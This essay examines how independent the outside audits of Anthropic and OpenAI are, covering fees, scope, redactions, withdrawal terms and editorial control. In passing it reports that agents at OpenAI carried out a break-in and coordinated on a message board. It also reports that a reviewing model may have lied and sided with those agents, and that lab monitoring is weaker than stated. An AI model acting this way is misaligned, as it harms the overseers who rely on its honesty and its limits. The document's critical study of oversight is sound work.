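| Who chose and paid the auditor? | METR ran the exercise and the companies agreed to join. METR's policy is to take no fee | OpenAI invited METR and Redwood. No fee, but about $400,000 in API credits | Anthropic works regularly with METR. No fee for the November work, but free use of its models | Anthropic chose Faculty and pays it |
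| Who set the scope and time, and what did the auditor see? | METR designed the process. It used each company's strongest internal models and saw private information about monitoring | OpenAI set the dates. METR had seven questions, six days on site and about 1,300 records of agents' work | Anthropic wrote the claims under review. For the November work, METR had eleven weeks and a private version of the risk report | Faculty works inside the company |
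| Who could cut text, and can readers tell? | Each company could withhold its own private information. METR noted only the cuts it thought highly relevant | OpenAI could remove anything non-public except the basic terms. The report marks the important cuts | Anthropic could remove anything non-public from the November reports. METR could say so, and say whether it mattered | Anthropic approves reports by evaluators that are new to it, which probably include Faculty |
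| Could the company withdraw unseen? | Yes, until it approved the use of its private information | OpenAI could have ended the work by not inviting the auditors back | Hard after 15 October, when Anthropic announced METR's access | Hard, because Anthropic had announced the appointment |

### Fees, free computing and goodwill

Faculty has the most obvious conflict of interest, because Anthropic pays it. According to a Next Web headline that Stan links to, Anthropic said when it announced the appointment that this was not how evaluation should work. In October Anthropic wrote that evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. One contract may not make a firm as large as Accenture dependent on Anthropic, but the fee could still matter a lot to the team that earns it. Anthropic could help readers judge by publishing the fee and any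 other business it does with Accenture.

METR doesn't charge the labs, but it accepts free use of their models. OpenAI gave it $400,000 in credits, about what Brundage and colleagues estimate a whole audit would cost at the lowest AI Assurance Level. Credits are less of a conflict of interest than a fee, because METR can't pay salaries with them and used these to study OpenAI's own accident.

The auditors still depended on OpenAI. Many of the records ran to millions of tokens (pieces of text a model processes), too long for the three auditors to read without AI. OpenAI let them process 40 million tokens a minute on the first visit and had raised the limit to 400 million by the third. A less helpful company could have kept the limit low and learned less from the audit.

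The model that analysed the records, GPT-5.6 Sol, was also OpenAI's, and about 5% of the agents in the attack ran on it. METR found that the model often took the point of view of the agent it was reviewing, and METR could not rule out that the model had lied. Repeating part of the analysis with another developer's model would have been a useful check, if OpenAI had allowed that model on its premises.

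METR also needs the labs to invite it back. In the August report, METR admits it was "consciously aware" that it might discourage companies from letting outsiders investigate serious incidents, and that this affected judgment calls during drafting, editing and redaction. OpenAI's comments also led to changes in the report's structure, emphasis and tone. METR stands by its substantive claims, but emphasis matters when most people read only the summary, and readers can't see how the earlier draft differed. METR could have published a list of the changes OpenAI asked for.

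In the May report, METR similarly admits that it left out some unflattering claims that it could not solidly defend and that had little to do with its main question, and that it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. Leaving out a weak claim is good practice, but METR may have demanded stronger evidence for unflattering claims than for flattering ones, and readers cannot check whether it did.

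### Who picked the questions and the evidence

The August investigation covered 26 June to 13 July, dates OpenAI chose. Its seven questions concerned what the agents did, how they worked together and how they reasoned. The auditors agreed not to examine how the behaviour arose in training, how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the agents had got into its systems, or whether the company's own investigation and repairs were adequate.

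People would judge OpenAI's managers on those questions. The report could therefore be completely accurate about the agents and still leave the company's conduct largely unexamined. It is not evidence that OpenAI handled the incident well, and METR did not claim that it was.

OpenAI originally planned a two-day visit. To its credit, it invited the auditors back twice after they pointed out gaps in their drafts. For the first two visits, it gave them about 285 records found by searching for signs of the break-in. For the third, it ran a much simpler search for agents that had used the main message board and added 1,196 records, some of which the auditors already had.

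A company that chooses the evidence can influence a report without editing it. To check for gaps in the evidence, METR randomly sampled 100 messages from the board and tried to trace each one to an agent in its records. It concluded that the agents it could study were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant messages. Readers should look for a test like this whenever a company has supplied the sample.

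The auditors could not question the internal model behind about 95% of the agents, because OpenAI had blocked access to it after the incident, even for its own researchers. They also could not search OpenAI's systems themselves, so they had to ask for each set of data.

METR had far more time at Anthropic in the autumn than at OpenAI. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks and held about 15 interviews. That comes to almost 140 working days, compared with at most 18 at OpenAI, where three people worked over six days.

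### What a redaction summary statement can assure

A redaction summary statement is an auditor's public note on whether a company's cuts removed anything important to the auditor's conclusions. METR put one at the front of both its May and August reports, saying in each that, apart from cuts noted in the text, the companies removed nothing important.

The auditor's statement is useful because the auditor has read the missing passages. It also gives the auditor some bargaining power, because a company that wants a clean statement must either leave the important evidence in or let the auditor describe what is missing.

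In August, OpenAI limited METR's public report to 30 raw excerpts from the agents' reasoning, citing intellectual property. METR's private report to the company had contained more than 100. The public report paraphrases some of the others and puts the paraphrases in curly brackets, so readers can tell which words were the agents' own. But they have to trust the auditors' reading of the excerpts that weren't quoted. The limit is hard to assess because whether an excerpt gives away a secret doesn't depend on how many others are published. OpenAI might reply that many excerpts together would reveal more about how it trains its models than any one of them.

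The auditor judges whether a cut is important. METR acknowledges that companies removed "a number of interesting pieces of color" from the May report without any note, and that it set a fairly high bar for objecting. Suppose companies make an important cut in 30% of audits. If auditors flag 90% of those cuts, then when an auditor reports no important cuts, there is still a 4% chance that the company made one. If auditors flag only half, the chance is 18%.

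A clean statement also covers only the conclusions left in the report. If an auditor drops a conclusion because it can't publish the evidence, the statement can still truthfully be clean, because that evidence is no longer important to anything the report says. The statement doesn't cover evidence the company never showed the auditor, either. A better version would also say whether the auditor dropped any findings because of the company's restrictions.

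The statement can also be a warning that the published report omits important evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses at the top that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers." METR could still publish its main conclusions freely, and it added a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

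METR's main conclusion was that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised by a multiple near 1.3 or 3. Readers can check part of this. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic's scores on a combined benchmark were rising 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. But when METR included other developers' models, the figure was 1.4. Someone who saw only the published evidence might reasonably be less confident than METR that the pace had about doubled.

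Anthropic's reason for the cuts is plausible, since facts about how a lab speeds up its research would help its rivals. But an outsider would need the same facts to judge how soon much stronger models will come. Because the trade secret and the evidence of risk are largely the same information, even careful editing could not protect one and publish the other.

### Comparing the public version with the private one

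An auditor can make a company's public claims more accurate without publishing the evidence. In its August risk report, Anthropic told the public that AI had sped up its research a good deal, but by less than a factor of two. Anthropic was less certain in the private version, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). Its central estimate was just under two and more likely too high than too low, but it thought the true figure could plausibly be above two.

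METR read both the public and private versions. It calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. Anthropic's public sentence was not false, but it made the company sound more certain than it was, which nobody could have discovered without the private version.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low. But it thought those models might plausibly have crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold for automated research.

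METR's best guess in the October review was that Anthropic was right to call the risk from misaligned models low, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do catastrophic harm. But examples that Anthropic had kept out of the public version led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. METR called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment."

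Readers of that review know whether the examples they couldn't see made the company look better or worse, which is much more useful than knowing only that something is missing. An auditor can nearly always disclose this much without revealing a secret, and a company that forbids it by contract is probably protecting its image.

### The option of leaving silently

For the May report, METR let each company withdraw at any time before approving the use of its private information, and promised not to reveal the withdrawal. METR offered these terms to persuade companies to join, since no law required them to. METR itself says the pilot "was not designed to provide robust accountability."

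If five companies had joined and the one with the worst monitoring had left in March, the report would still have described four companies, and the statement summarizing its redactions would still have been true. Readers would have thought the industry was safer than it was. Nothing suggests this happened, but because of the terms, outsiders can't rule it out.

A company can also threaten to use this option when it argues over redactions. An auditor who has spent weeks on a study will be reluctant to lose a quarter of it to keep one paragraph.

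In other ways the May terms were stronger than those for the August investigation. No company had the right to approve the final report. METR sent each company a draft as notice a week before publication and made only minor corrections and additions in response.

METR tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026. METR could solve most of the problem by announcing the participants on the first day. Even if it doesn't, readers can compare the next list with the last one and ask any company no longer listed why it is absent.

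### The dispute over who may publish what

In September 2026 Dario Amodei said that outside evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised them "editorial independence" a few days later. On 13 October Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) reported, citing two people familiar with the talks, that both companies had privately asked for something different. Stan, who relays the same story, says that until at least 5 October both wanted strict control over what evaluators could publish, but that by 8 October Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have moved on.

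The companies feared that evaluators working in their offices would carry secrets to rivals. Reuters reported that the two sides were discussing whether lab employees should watch the evaluators work, and whether to bar evaluators from working in more than one lab at a time.

Both measures would make audits worse, though the fear behind them is reasonable. An engineer is unlikely to tell an auditor about an ignored warning with a manager in the room, especially after OpenAI's dismissals that month. Limiting each evaluator to one lab would leave some companies without a good evaluator, because so few are qualified, and would stop evaluators from noticing that two labs had made the same mistake.

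Evaluators can themselves reduce the risk of leaks. In a February post on how it protects confidential information, METR (2026) describes six levels of secrecy. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename.

Anthropic told Reuters that the account did not fit all of its work, because evaluators it already knew controlled their methods, their findings and what they published. But it acknowledged that it reviews and approves reports by new evaluators while they learn how its models work. OpenAI told Reuters it did not want to approve whole reports. It usually removes confidential details, and evaluators can say when the cuts are large.

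Neither reply, as Stan relays them, denies that the company asked for strict control in early October. Anthropic has a fair point that a new evaluator may misunderstand its models, but it could correct mistakes by commenting on a draft, without the power to block the report. New evaluators are probably the least able to resist that power. OpenAI's distinction between cutting details and approving reports is also weaker than it sounds, because a company that can remove any non-public fact can leave readers little reason to believe a report's conclusions.

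### What the companies agreed to afterwards

Two days after the Reuters story, Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR. Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that six METR employees would work in Anthropic's offices and publish their conclusions without a company veto. But Anthropic could still require some redactions, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). In the November assessment, METR published the conclusions it wanted to, but Anthropic redacted most of the best evidence for them.

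OpenAI's agreements of 16 November are more detailed. Apollo Research has a team of six working inside the company for four months, and will publish two reports on whether models could secretly work against their developers. Under terms that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but may not request cuts merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the cuts affect its conclusions and readers' ability to judge them.

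That is an improvement on the August terms, which let OpenAI remove anything non-public for any reason. But an unfavourable finding will often contain confidential information, so OpenAI can usually give an acceptable reason for wanting it removed. The promise would be much stronger if an independent person could read the disputed passage and rule on it.

Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it another way. If an engineer said that a monitor had been off for a month, Apollo would need the logs or OpenAI's confirmation to publish that. The rule guards against rumours and honest mistakes, but it also gives OpenAI some control over whether its employees' statements are published. Apollo may still report that OpenAI declined to confirm something and explain how this limits its conclusions.

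METR's new agreement covers OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far (training in which a model learns from rewards). OpenAI chose the run, but METR will set its own priorities within it. Goodfire, another assessor, will study the inner workings of OpenAI's models, mainly for the company's researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work, though Goodfire will also publish some findings. He relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Goodfire's work may make OpenAI's models safer, but it shouldn't count as an independent check.

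Former OpenAI safety researchers found the conditions of the November agreements unacceptable, according to Mowshowitz.

### Whether limited access is better than none

Some critics think no audit on such terms should be called independent. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff and Anthropic could take away any authority it has. Gyges also quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some lab staff. Gyges thinks the rules for financial auditors would probably force METR to withdraw because of such ties.

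Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the government supervisors who work inside some banks. Gyges is right that the comparison fails because the evaluators lack the supervisors' authority. Anthropic can end METR's access whenever it likes, whereas a bank can't dismiss its supervisors. An airline also can't choose who investigates a plane crash in the United States or decide which days the investigators may ask about.

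The objection that an auditor has friends inside the lab is harder to weigh, because those friends may make the auditor more lenient but may also tell it where to look. Few people without such ties understand frontier models well enough to audit them, so a strict rule against social ties would currently exclude many of the best candidates. A sensible minimum is for each audit report to disclose its writers' social ties to the lab, and for someone without such ties to review the draft.

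METR defends its approach by pointing to its results. It called the May report "an excellent step forward" and wrote that the August investigation set an excellent precedent. The public would know much less without this work. OpenAI's own report on the Hugging Face attack omitted how many agents took part, and Anthropic's risk report omitted how close its private estimate was to two. The terms have also improved in some respects since the spring, partly because METR published the earlier ones and others could criticise them.

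But limited access is no better than none if people mistake it for full access. A company can advertise that outsiders have investigated it, and few customers will read far enough to learn which questions the company ruled out. Limited audits could also make a law requiring proper ones seem less urgent. Both dangers grow if auditors are vague about the terms of their access, which METR has mostly avoided.

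Under these terms, companies can remove METR's evidence, and METR needs their goodwill, so nearly all the pressure on it is towards leniency. When it criticises a company anyway, as it did over Anthropic's monitoring, readers can be fairly confident that the criticism is deserved. They should be more careful with the reassurances in its reports and look for the evidence behind them.
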